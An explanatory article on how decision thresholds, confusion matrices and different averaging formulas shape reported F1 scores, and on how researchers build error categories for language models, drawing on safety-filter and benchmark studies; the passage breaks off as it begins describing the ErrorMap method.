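# Evaluating a model by category of error, and how decision thresholds change a reported F1 score

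## Background: from a model's scores to F1, and what counts as a category of error

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam or not, tumour or not, and harmful message or not. People who build or buy one want to know how often it goes wrong, and in which direction. The F1 score is a common way to summarise this in a single number between 0 and 1. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of cases deserving a flag that get one), and it is high only when both are high.

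In a hypothetical example, a company tests its filter for harmful messages on 10,000 messages. Human readers have judged 1,000 of them harmful and 9,000 harmless.

### From scores to decisions

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a yes. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses rain to illustrate the difference between these two steps. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision.

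A filter built on a neural network computes its score in the network's last stage. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a filter that screens AI assistants' answers. Its network condenses the user's request, the answer and any image into one list of numbers. A small final component measures how close that list is to two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content, and converts the difference into a probability of harm. If the probability reaches a set value, the software cuts the answer off.

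Other designs give more than one score. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that gives each message 14 scores, one for each kind of harm in its policy, and counts the message as harmful if any score is at least 0.5. Some language models instead write out a verdict in words. Evaluators can still get a score from the probability the model gave to each possible verdict, but Ovalle and colleagues found that such scores bunch up near 0 and 1 in models that reason before answering, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

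The decision threshold is the score at or above which a case counts as positive. In some software, including scikit-learn, the score must be strictly above the threshold. The difference matters only when many cases have exactly the same score, as happens with a small decision tree that can output only a few values. Scikit-learn's default thresholds are 0.5 for probabilities and 0 for other scores, but according to its guide, these suit few real uses. Doctors looking for tumours would want a threshold well below 0.5, since a missed cancer does far more harm than another test.

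*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) contrasts a fixed threshold with flagging a fixed share of cases, such as the 5% with the highest scores. Flagging a fixed share might suit a review team with limited hours, but whether a message is flagged then depends on which other messages arrive with it, rather than only on its own score as with a fixed threshold.

### The confusion matrix and the rates that come from it

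Once the threshold is in place, every test case lands in one of four cells. The table of those cells is the confusion matrix. For the invented filter it looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 true positives (TP) | 200 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives (FN) | 8,800 true negatives (TN) |

A false positive here is a harmless message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that gets through. *ExpGuard* (2026), which evaluates filters for finance, health care and law, describes a trade-off between the two errors, over-blocking and "safety slips".

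"Harmful" in the column heading means only that the people or programs that labelled the test set marked the message as harmful, and labellers disagree. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label their training data, and the panel's labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 88% of user requests and 83% of assistant responses.

The four counts are less independent than they look. With the test set fixed, the columns must add up to 1,000 and 9,000, so, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out, only two of the four can vary freely. Anyone who knows the make-up of the test set, plus TP and FP, can fill in the rest. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

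| Measure | Formula | Invented filter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP/(TP+FP) | 800/1,000 = 0.80 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP/(TP+FN) | 800/1,000 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP/(FP+TN) | 200/9,000 = 0.022 |
| Prevalence | (TP+FN)/(TP+FP+FN+TN) | 1,000/10,000 = 0.10 |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 1,600/2,000 = 0.80 |

The filter's operating point at this threshold is its recall and false positive rate. Some evaluations replace recall with the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall, or 0.20 here.

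Precision and the false positive rate are easy to mix up, because both go by the number of false alarms. They divide by different totals. The 200 false positives are a fifth of everything the filter flags, and they are also about one in 45 of the harmless messages. Both statements are true, and it is not hard to guess which one a vendor would put in the brochure. Prevalence connects them:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

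With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80 again. The 1979 textbook chapter that introduced F1 also contains this formula, with "fallout" for the false positive rate and "generality" for prevalence.

F1 itself is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: take the reciprocal of each, average the two, and take the reciprocal of the result. This comes to

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

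which simplifies to the count formula in the table. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two inputs than the ordinary average does. A system with precision and recall both at 0.50 gets an F1 of 0.50, while one with precision 0.80 and recall 0.20 gets 0.32, although the ordinary average is 0.50 in both cases.

The advantage of F1 over accuracy, the share of all cases the classifier gets right, is clearest when positives are rare. The invented filter has an accuracy of 96%, but a filter that never flags anything would score 90% on the same messages because it would be right about the 9,000 harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0. The F1 formula avoids this problem by leaving out true negatives, though that has drawbacks of its own.

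An F1 score also describes a model only at a particular threshold. On user requests, Ovalle and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.8% for their filter and 88.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, each at its default setting. When they reset the thresholds so that each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, their filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

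### Where F1 came from

F1 began in document search. A search engine returns some documents and leaves others, a user finds some of them relevant, and the overlap gives precision and recall. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, wanted one number for the two and proposed a measure of effectiveness, E, for which lower is better:

E = 1 − 1/(α/P + (1 − α)/R)

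P is precision, R is recall, and α sets how much weight precision gets. At α = ½, E equals 1 − F1, which is the number of documents that are relevant or retrieved but not both, divided by the number relevant plus the number retrieved. For the invented filter, that is 400/2,000, or 0.20. Van Rijsbergen did not think this interpretation was enough to justify the measure, and built a longer argument on the mathematical theory of measurement, taking most of it from a 1974 article. The most important step is the assumption that a user may give up a unit of precision for a unit of recall, but will not make the same trade a second time. The harmonic mean fits that assumption, but so do other averages, including the geometric mean, and Christen and colleagues conclude that the choice of the harmonic mean "seems arbitrary".

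The name arrived in 1992, at the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4), where research groups competed to extract facts about terrorist incidents from text. The organisers had trouble ranking the systems, since recall and precision often mattered equally and tended to move in opposite directions. As Chinchor, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* (1992), explains, they turned to "van Rijsbergen's F-measure", in a general form:

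Fβ = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Here β is how many times as important recall is as precision, and β = 1 gives F1. Van Rijsbergen never used that name for the measure. Christen and colleagues report that the computer scientist David Lewis recalled someone at MUC-4 mistaking a different function F in the book for the measure. That function was most likely the chapter's general rule for combining precision and recall, which is called F and equals E. If so, F originally stood for a quantity that rises as performance gets worse.

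*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) defined F with β = 1 as 1 − E and used it to score programs that sort news headlines by topic. The measure then spread to computer vision, medical imaging and classification in general, often without much thought. Christen and colleagues counted Google Scholar hits year by year and found that publications mentioning the measure had increased about a hundredfold since 1980. Hit counts are imprecise, but Christen and colleagues also read individual papers and found that influential ones used F1 without giving a reason, or because earlier work had. The habit persists in the testing of safety filters. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters that screen AI systems' reasoning as well as their answers, calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness".

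### Three things that go by the name "category"

"Category" has at least three meanings in this literature, and results broken down by one kind of category can't be used to answer a question about another.

A category can be a class label, one of the answers a classifier can give. Lewis and Gale used ten, including "bonds", "budget" and "hostages", and treated each as a separate yes-or-no task with its own F1. The definition of a label determines which answers count as correct. Lewis and Gale assigned a headline to "bonds" whenever certain strings of letters appeared in the news agency's keyword for the story. Under this rule, the label applied to an obituary of James Bond, the ornithologist, but not to a story about the Treasury moving its borrowing away from long-term bonds. A classifier that assigned the obituary to "bonds" would therefore score a true positive.

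A category can also be a kind of input, such as fraud messages or messages in Spanish. An input category includes both the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and the model's task is the same in every category. Ovalle and colleagues used one threshold for all requests and report that their filter caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons and 76.3% of those about cyber offence. In both categories, a request counted as caught if the filter flagged it at all.

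The same 14 names also serve as class labels in that system, because the filter gives a separate score for each. Suppose a fraud message gets a high score for "illegal activities" and a low one for "fraud". It counts as caught if we measure how many fraud messages the filter flags under any label, but as a miss if we measure whether the filter applied the label "fraud" correctly. This is plausible, since Ovalle and colleagues give fraud and illegal activities as an example of harms that often occur together.

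Finally, a category can be a kind of mistake, called an error category. False positives and false negatives are the two broadest, and many tasks need finer ones. At MUC-4, a system had to fill slots in a form, such as the name of a victim, and the scoring program sorted each answer into correct, partial, incorrect, missing (the system left blank a slot that had an answer) or spurious (it filled a slot it should have left blank). The program's report gave F1 on one line at the bottom.

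In *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (1993), Chinchor and Sundheim complained that F had become "the one metric of focus". The organisers demoted it to an unofficial score and replaced it with an overall error rate, along with separate rates for missing answers, spurious answers and substitutions (a wrong answer where a right one belonged). Precision and recall hide substitutions by counting each one as a missing answer plus a spurious one. Chinchor and Sundheim thought developers now had to find the sources of their errors and fix them. An overall error rate alone does not show those sources either. In their made-up example, two systems have the same error rate of 73%, but one missed nothing and mostly gave wrong answers, while the other missed 44% of what it should have found.

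The invented message filter has one class label, "harmful", and its 1,000 harmful messages fall into four input categories. Suppose now that the company is choosing between two filters, A and B. Both produce exactly the confusion matrix given earlier, with 800 true positives, 200 false positives, 200 false negatives and 8,800 true negatives, so both have an F1 of 0.80. They reach the 800 differently:

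| Kind of harmful message | In the test set | Filter A catches | Filter B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| Fraud | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Weapons instructions | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Filter A lets through 60 of the 100 messages that encourage self-harm, and filter B lets through 20. A misses 30 messages that give weapons instructions, and B misses 10. For harassment, A misses 60 and B misses 120, so each filter misses 150 messages across the three categories.

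## What one F1 score leaves out

To choose between filters A and B, the company has to go back to the messages and calculate recall for each kind of harm. Filter A lets through three times as many self-harm and weapons messages as B, but both filters have the same four counts in the confusion matrix. Any measure that uses only those counts, such as F1, accuracy, precision or the false positive rate, will be the same for both.

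The table below does this for A, B and a third invented filter, which also catches 800 messages: 450 harassment messages, 225 fraud messages, 95 that encourage self-harm and 30 that give weapons instructions.

| Kind of harmful message | Filter A | Filter B | Third filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (600) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fraud (250) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Encouraging self-harm (100) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
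| Weapons instructions (50) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall over all 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the four recalls | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row shows macro recall, which gives the 50 weapons messages the same total weight as the 600 harassment messages. A scores well below B on this measure. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) interprets macro recall for class labels, and the interpretation also applies to kinds of harm. If we choose a kind of harm at random, then a random message of that kind, macro recall is the chance that the filter catches it.

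Macro recall is also a mean, so it too can hide differences in recall between classes. The third filter ties with B at 0.80 but misses 20 of the 50 weapons messages, twice as many as B. For tasks where every class matters, Opitz suggests a geometric mean, which drops further when one recall is low. But that would lower the third filter's score only from 0.80 to 0.79.

In 2017, 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral at SemEval, an annual language-processing competition for research groups. The organisers ranked them by macro recall, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. Opitz later examined the results by class and found that one of the winners had recognised 87.8% of the tweets in one class but only 51.4% in another. The fifth-placed system had a macro recall of 66.9%, but its recall was between 64.0% and 69.8% in all three classes, and its accuracy was the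 highest of the top eight. Someone who didn't know what mix of tweets to expect could reasonably have preferred it.

Recent safety filters are uneven in the same way. Ovalle and colleagues built a filter that had the highest F1 of the eight models they compared. With every model limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, it also caught the largest share of harmful requests in 11 of 14 categories. In the other three, at least one rival did better, by 4.5 percentage points for chemical weapons, 4.3 for cyber offence and 1.8 for illegal activities. These gaps are small, and the largest gap on the assistants' responses favoured the filter. It caught 94.9% of harmful responses about child safety outside sexual content, while the next best models caught 42%. A buyer concerned about one particular harm would learn more from these figures than from the F1 scores.

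### Objections to F1 itself

The tie between A and B comes from the confusion matrix, but F1 also produces ties between classifiers whose confusion matrices are very different. Christen and colleagues illustrate this with three classifiers, here labelled X, Y and Z, on a test set of 300 positive and 700 negative cases:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
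| X | 250 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.769 |
| Y | 195 | 12 | 105 | 688 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Z | 280 | 148 | 20 | 552 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.769 |

Suppose the positive cases are people with cancer. Y misses 105 of the 300 patients, who go home undiagnosed, and flags 12 healthy people, who get a needless test. Z misses 20 patients and flags 148 healthy people. Few hospitals would treat Y and Z as interchangeable.

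The ties follow a simple rule. On a test set with n positive cases, every classifier with a given F1 satisfies

FP = (2/F1 − 1) × TP − n

The factor in brackets is the number of extra false positives that one extra true positive offsets. For X, Y and Z it is 1.6. For the invented message filter, with its F1 of 0.80, it is 1.5, so catching two more harmful messages offsets blocking three more harmless ones. At an F1 of 0.50 it would be 3. The factor depends only on the classifier's current F1. Nobody at the company chose it, and it doesn't reflect how bad it is to miss a message about self-harm or to block a harmless one.

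Christen and colleagues make a related objection by rewriting F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = p × recall + (1 − p) × precision, where p = precision/(precision + recall)

The weight p comes from the classifier's own results. It is 0.59 for Y and 0.41 for Z, so F1 weights recall about 1.4 times as heavily as precision for Y, and 0.7 times as heavily for Z. Christen and colleagues liken this to measuring with an elastic ruler. They argue that the importance of recall should depend on the task and should not change when a neural network replaces another kind of classifier.

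The shifting weight is deliberate if, as van Rijsbergen assumed, users will not keep trading precision for recall at the same rate. The objection then matters only to people who want a fixed trade between the two, although that probably includes most people who can quantify the harm of each error. Christen and colleagues propose fixing the problem by setting the thresholds so that all the classifiers flag the same number of cases, which makes p equal for all of them. Filters A and B already meet this condition, since each flags 1,000 messages, but the company still can't tell them apart by F1.

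F1 also leaves out true negatives. X correctly clears 86% of the negative cases and Y clears 98%, yet their F1 scores are equal. On a fixed test set, F1 does reflect true negatives indirectly, because each additional false positive lowers the score and means one fewer true negative. But F1 doesn't account for the total number of negatives. If the company added 90,000 easy harmless messages to its test and the filter passed them all, the false positive rate would fall from 2.2% to 0.2% and F1 would remain 0.80.

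F1 therefore depends on which class counts as positive. If the company treated "harmless" as the positive class, the same filter with the same 400 mistakes would have an F1 of 0.98. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives an example from software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time and otherwise a verb. A program that always answers "noun" has 100% recall and 90% precision, for an F1 of 0.95, but never finds a verb. According to Powers, developers in this field commonly raised their F-scores by making programs guess like this instead of using a proper statistical method, so a better system could get a lower score.

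*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that a language model used to judge other models' answers can also get a high F1 score when it is excellent on positive cases but poor on negative ones. This matters when people use the judge to estimate how often a model misbehaves, because mistakes in either direction distort the estimate.

The last objection is that precision and recall each estimate a probability, but their harmonic mean, F1, does not. Christen and colleagues compare F1 to a university grade average, which is a useful summary but does not correspond to a real attribute the way height or weight does.

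F1's lack of a plain meaning hardly matters to someone who only wants to choose the best classifier, because a related score that has one, TP/(TP+FP+FN), always ranks classifiers in the same order. That score is the share of cases flagged correctly, out of all cases that are positive, flagged or both, and it is 0.67 for the invented filter. The lack of meaning causes more trouble when people average F1 scores over several datasets or classes. In Powers's words, "If we are talking F-measure, we don't know what we are talking about". Precision is a rate per flagged case and recall is a rate per positive case, so it is unclear what an average of scores that combine them represents.

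These flaws can change which of two models comes out ahead. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, looked at published results for about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background in 53 videos. Precision and recall agreed on the better program for 62% of pairs, and in those cases F1 must also agree. For the remaining pairs, they compared F1 with the ranking exactly halfway between the precision and recall rankings, counted in swaps of neighbouring places. F1 agreed with the halfway ranking on 78% of these pairs on average, but on only 52% in the worst video. They also proved that the F1 ranking approaches the precision ranking as positives become rare, as they usually are for a safety filter.

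Piérard and colleagues' findings partly favor F1. They tested it against a set of axioms, basic rules that a measure should obey if its rankings are to make sense. F1 satisfied the axioms, while rankings by the arithmetic or geometric mean of precision and recall did not. This partly answers Christen and colleagues' charge that the harmonic mean is an arbitrary choice, but only for people who accept the axioms.

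*An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms* (Sebastiani, 2015) tests F1 against a set of axioms and rejects it as unsatisfactory. One axiom is that correcting a single wrong decision must always raise the score. F1 breaks this axiom for a filter that catches none of the messages it should, because its score is 0 whether it blocks none of 9,000 harmless messages or all of them. Another axiom requires a classifier that flags everything to get the same score on every test set, but its F1 is 0.67 when half the cases are positive and 0.33 when a fifth are. The first failure will rarely matter in practice, since such a filter is useless anyway. The second is more serious, because an F1 of 0.67 can be a respectable result on one test set and a trivial one on another.

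### Where F1 fits

F1 suits tasks in which correct rejections have no value and nobody can sensibly count them. Document search, where F1 began, is the best example. A search engine correctly leaves out an enormous number of irrelevant documents, and adding another million of them to the collection should not improve its score. Biologists use the same formula, called the Dice coefficient, to measure how similar two organisms are. They count the features that both organisms have and those that only one has, but leave out those that neither has because that list could be endless. Even Powers accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" for people interested in only one class.

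Christen and colleagues recommend considering F1 only when there is clear evidence that misclassifying one of the classes does not matter. Taken literally, this would rule out F1 for search too, because users mind irrelevant results, which F1 counts as false positives. A condition that fits the formula better is that the number of correctly classified negatives does not matter.

By that test, F1 can be a good measure of a message filter in one job and a poor measure of the same filter in another. Ovalle and colleagues built theirs to help teams decide which logged conversations a person should read. False positives waste the readers' time and false negatives leave violations undiscovered, so precision and recall cover the main concerns, even if F1 combines them using a trade-off that no one chose. If the filter blocked live messages instead, people who send harmless ones would want to know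 how likely they were to be blocked. That probability is the false positive rate, which could be 2.2%, 0.2% or many other values when F1 is 0.80.

### Averages that share a name

With more than one class, there are several ways to combine the results into a single F1, and they can give very different answers. The invented filter has only two classes, "harmful" and "harmless", but that is enough to see it:

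| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "harmful" | 1,600/2,000 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "harmless" | 17,600/18,000 | 0.98 |
| Macro F1 | plain mean of the two | 0.89 |
| Weighted F1 | 10% × 0.80 + 90% × 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Micro F1 | 19,200/20,000 | 0.96 |

Macro F1 weights every class equally. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test set, so here the harmless messages affect the score most. Micro F1 pools the counts for all classes before applying the formula. The filter has 800 true positives for "harmful" and 8,800 for "harmless", a total of 9,600. Each of its 400 mistakes is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the pooled totals are 400 of each.

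Opitz shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when every case has exactly one correct class and gets exactly one answer, so reporting both gives the same number twice. The equality fails when a case can have several labels or when the evaluator leaves a class out of the pooled counts. Weighted F1 matches the other two here only because this filter has equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and an extra mistake can sometimes raise weighted F1.

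Macro F1 is the usual choice for people who don't want a large class to outweigh a small one. It only partly prevents this, because each class's F1 still depends on how common the other classes are, as *Balanced Accuracy* and Opitz both point out. It also gives filters A and B the same score, because its classes are the answers a filter can give, and both filters have the same results for "harmful" and for "harmless". The company would need further assumptions to average an F1 for each kind of harm instead, because the 200 false positives are harmless messages and there is no obvious way to divide them among the four kinds.

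There is a further complication, which is that "macro F1" has two definitions. One takes the F1 of each class and averages them, as in the table. The other averages the precisions, averages the recalls, and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compare the two, and one of their examples works well as a story about a bad message filter. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 10,100 harmless messages, and the filter flags all the harmful ones and 10,000 of the harmless ones:

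| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100/10,100 = 0.0099 | 100/100 = 1 | 0.0196 |
| Harmless | 100/100 = 1 | 100/10,100 = 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Mean | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

By the first definition, macro F1 is 0.0196, the mean in the last column. By the second, it is 0.505, the harmonic mean of 0.505 and 0.505. The filter classifies 200 of the 10,200 messages correctly, or about 2%, so the first number describes its performance better. The second formula is misleading because it averages recall across the two classes, and does the same with precision, before computing F1. One class's perfect recall then offsets the other's very low recall, and likewise for precision, before F1 can penalize the imbalance between precision and recall within each class.

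Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives the lower score, and that the two agree only when precision equals recall in every class. The invented filter meets that condition, so it gets 0.89 either way. The gap can approach 0.5 with an even number of classes and 0.44 with three. The choice of formula can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. Opitz and Burst also generated 1,000 two-class test sets with a 95-to-5 split and scored random guesses on them. The highest macro F1 was about 0.41 by the first formula and about 0.56 by the second.

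Opitz quotes a team that entered a SemEval task in 2023 and tuned its system for one macro F1, unaware that the organisers were using the other. To find out how common unclear reporting was, Opitz reviewed 42 papers from five recent years of SemEval in which organisers described a classification task and its results. Macro F1 was the most common measure. Only ten of the papers (23.8%) gave a formula for the measure they used.

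Reasons for the choice of measure were even rarer. Opitz found a sensible argument in 10.9% of the papers, or about five, and a weak one in 14.3%. A typical weak argument was that the classes were imbalanced, with no explanation of how the measure would deal with that. The other 73.8% gave no argument or only a phrase such as "As is standard". The sorting of arguments reflects Opitz's own judgement, and SemEval covers only language processing. Still, these papers announce the rules of a competition, so one would expect the organisers to explain the scoring.

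### Hidden profiles in current language models

Language models usually get a single score for a whole benchmark, most often accuracy instead of F1, and this loses detail in the same way. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measured how often AI assistants gave unsafe responses to harmful requests, and broke the results down into six types of harm. In a test with spoken requests, Gemini 3 Flash had the most uneven profile. Its rate of unsafe responses for physical harm was 28.2 percentage points below its overall rate, and its rate for psychological harm was 17.2 points above. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower overall rate but was also disproportionately likely to respond unsafely when the harm was psychological. A company building a companionship app would want to know that before relying on the overall rate.

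*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) looked for such profiles across a much wider range of subjects. It presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with about 839,000 questions. A language model labelled each question by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 33,000 of the English questions. In 29.5% of all possible pairs of models, the better model in science was the worse one in "art & sports". A typical model's best and worst subject rankings were five places apart.

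Some of those reversals must involve models that were nearly equal to start with, where a small difference is enough to swap them. The same study also compared pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, and found a median difference of only 1.24 points. When the researchers instead averaged the absolute differences within each of the six broad subjects, the median was 4.70 points. Random variation explains part of this increase, since absolute differences cannot cancel out, but with thousands of questions for a typical subject, it is unlikely to produce a gap of that size alone. The labelling model assigned the right subject in 87.1% of the cases the researchers checked, so some questions were probably counted under the wrong subject. The study also left out the strongest commercial models.

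Scores can also hide changes in a single model. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks. A reliable model should ignore these strings, and most models appeared to. Accuracy on any one benchmark changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. To measure the effect on individual questions, Zhang and colleagues asked each one 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, then subtracted an estimate of the variation due to chance.

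The answers had changed much more than the averages suggested, most clearly for GPT-4.1. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, averaged 78.0% with or without the nonsense text. But on the tenth of the questions where accuracy dropped most, it fell by 19.7 points, and gains on other questions made up for the loss. On the worst tenth for each of the other models, accuracy fell by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 for GPT-5.5. There was practically no correlation between models in which questions were affected, so a question that is fragile for one model may not be fragile for another.

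Some averages did change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. In most of the tests, the models also answered without reasoning first, which is not how people use them for hard problems. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work through each question step by step, its drop on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro shrank from 19.7 points to 6.4. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, but it still did much worse on some questions at its highest reasoning setting.

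The nonsense text also changed the kinds of mistakes GPT-5.4 made. Zhang and colleagues used language models to compare its answers with and without the text, on questions where its accuracy had shifted by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, wrong calculations made up 62% of the mistakes the text introduced and 37% of those it removed. For solving the wrong problem, the shares were 6% and 21%.

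## Choosing the categories of error

Zhang and colleagues found that nonsense text led GPT-5.4 to make more calculation errors. They could report this only because they had sorted its answers by type of mistake. The choice of categories affects the results, and the first decision is whether the categories should describe the questions or the mistakes.

### Sorting by question or by mistake

Many benchmarks already label their questions by subject, so using input categories takes almost no extra work. These categories show where a model fails, but not why. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer can have many causes. A model that fails a geometry question may have misread it, miscalculated, or found the right answer but broken a formatting rule.

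One of their examples asks for all positive integer solutions to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the different orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. Categorizing the error by input would make it a failure in mathematics, and a developer might respond with more training in number theory, even though a lack of number theory didn't cause the error.

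Ashury-Tahan and colleagues judged that about 44% of errors on three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning had little to do with reasoning. Half of those were computation errors, which many people would call failures of mathematical reasoning. Reclassifying them that way lowers the figure to about 22%.

Input categories were enough to choose between filters A and B, because the company only needed to know which harms each one missed. They are less useful to the engineers who have to improve filter A, because they don't show whether indirect wording, odd spelling or something else causes it to miss self-harm messages. Somebody has to read the messages to find out, which is the main drawback of sorting errors by type of mistake.

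### A fixed list or a new one

A team can take its error categories from earlier work or draw up new ones from the errors it observes. Existing categories let the team compare this year's model with last year's, or its own results with published ones, but new categories fit the system better.

*VASTU* (2026) is an example of a new list made by hand. The study tested whether language models could recognise comments that Reddit communities value, and the researchers examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. Two researchers separately read the model's explanations for 50 of these and noted recurring justifications without starting from a list, a method social scientists call open coding. They then settled their differences and wrote a codebook saying what each category includes and excludes, and one of them applied it to the other 100 mistakes. They ended up with six categories, including a "profanity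 penalty" for comments that GPT-4o rejected because of casual swearing. A general-purpose list would probably not have included that category. But the categories depend on the reasons GPT-4o gave, which may not be what caused the mistakes.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 programs, written by seven language models, that either failed to compile or crashed. They adapted a list of error categories that other researchers had drawn from 728 programs for LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. They removed labels that made sense only on LeetCode, merged some that overlapped, and dropped "syntax error" because narrower labels already covered it. They also added a category for programs that use a library without importing it. With the standard prompt, this mistake made up 57% of the compilation errors in C++.

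Lists of error categories also go out of date. Missing imports accounted for more than half of the C++ compilation errors from six of the models, but only one of the 102 from gpt-oss-120b, the newest. Fifteen of those 102 (15%) fell under "other", compared with at most 4% for the other models.

A team that needs a new list of error categories can keep some comparability with an older list by publishing how the two correspond. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers AI agents that work for different people and hold private information, while an older list, MAST, came from agents that share a workspace. The 2026 paper pairs each of its categories with the nearest one in MAST and notes whether the failure is the same, more acute, different in meaning or entirely new. Of the five categories of failure in finding other agents and delegating to them, two were new.

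Researchers now use language models for much of the drafting of error categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five models from different companies for open coding, so that their different biases might broaden the coverage. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro proposed seven categories, which the researchers then expanded and restructured by hand. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a model read errors in batches, keeping every existing category word for word and adding one only when an error fit nowhere. After a final consolidation, this produced 8 categories with 56 subcategories, but another run could give slightly different ones. It therefore makes sense to draw up a list once, from a sample of errors, and keep it fixed for later comparisons.

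### How many labels, and how many categories

If each error gets one label, the shares add up to 100% and are easy to compare. But an error can have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels. Nogueira and colleagues allowed several labels for a compilation failure but only one for a crash. This seems reasonable, since a compiler can report many faults in one program, while a crash usually has a single immediate cause.

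In a chain of reasoning, an early mistake often makes the later steps wrong too, so labelling every mistake would count the effects of one error many times. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues label only the first major error. But this can hide a second, unrelated fault, which will remain after a developer fixes the first.

Deciding which error is major also takes judgement. In the problem about cubes, Gemini first stopped searching before it had ruled out solutions in which the largest number is 9. This error did not affect the answer, because no such solutions exist. Gemini then left two valid solutions out of its answer. The model that analysed the answer listed both errors and chose the label "Incomplete solution set".

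Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Architecture of Errors* that published lists usually have 8 to 20 categories. They take this as evidence that models keep failing in the same few ways. The lists may also be short because people ask for short ones. For example, the prompt in the time-series study specified fewer than ten categories.

Arbuzov and colleagues also estimate how much reading a longer list would take. They assume that

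number of categories found ≤ A + σ × ln T

where T is the number of failures examined, and A and σ are constants for the field. With σ at 1.85, their cautious estimate, and a list that grows as fast as this limit allows, five more categories would take about 15 times as many failures. But they based σ on the final sizes of a few published lists, without tracking how any list grew. They mention an alternative, which is that new categories might turn up the way new words do in a growing collection of texts, roughly in line with the square root of T. In that case, going from 10 categories to 15 would take only two to three times as many failures.

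Separating two categories of error is of little practical use if both have the same fix. Arbuzov and colleagues note that a Python interpreter can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting. A developer deciding whether to give a model an interpreter can treat these as one category.

A list also needs a category for errors that fit nowhere else, because otherwise people will force them into categories where they don't belong. Having few errors in that category is a good sign only if the labels are reliable. Nogueira and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini assign the labels, and it put between 1.6% and 3.6% of compilation errors under "other", depending on the programming language. In a sample they compared with human labels, the model had correctly labeled only 13 of the 25 errors that belonged there.

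### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

ErrorMap, the method that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues developed, uses a language model to build the list and apply it. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It works as follows:

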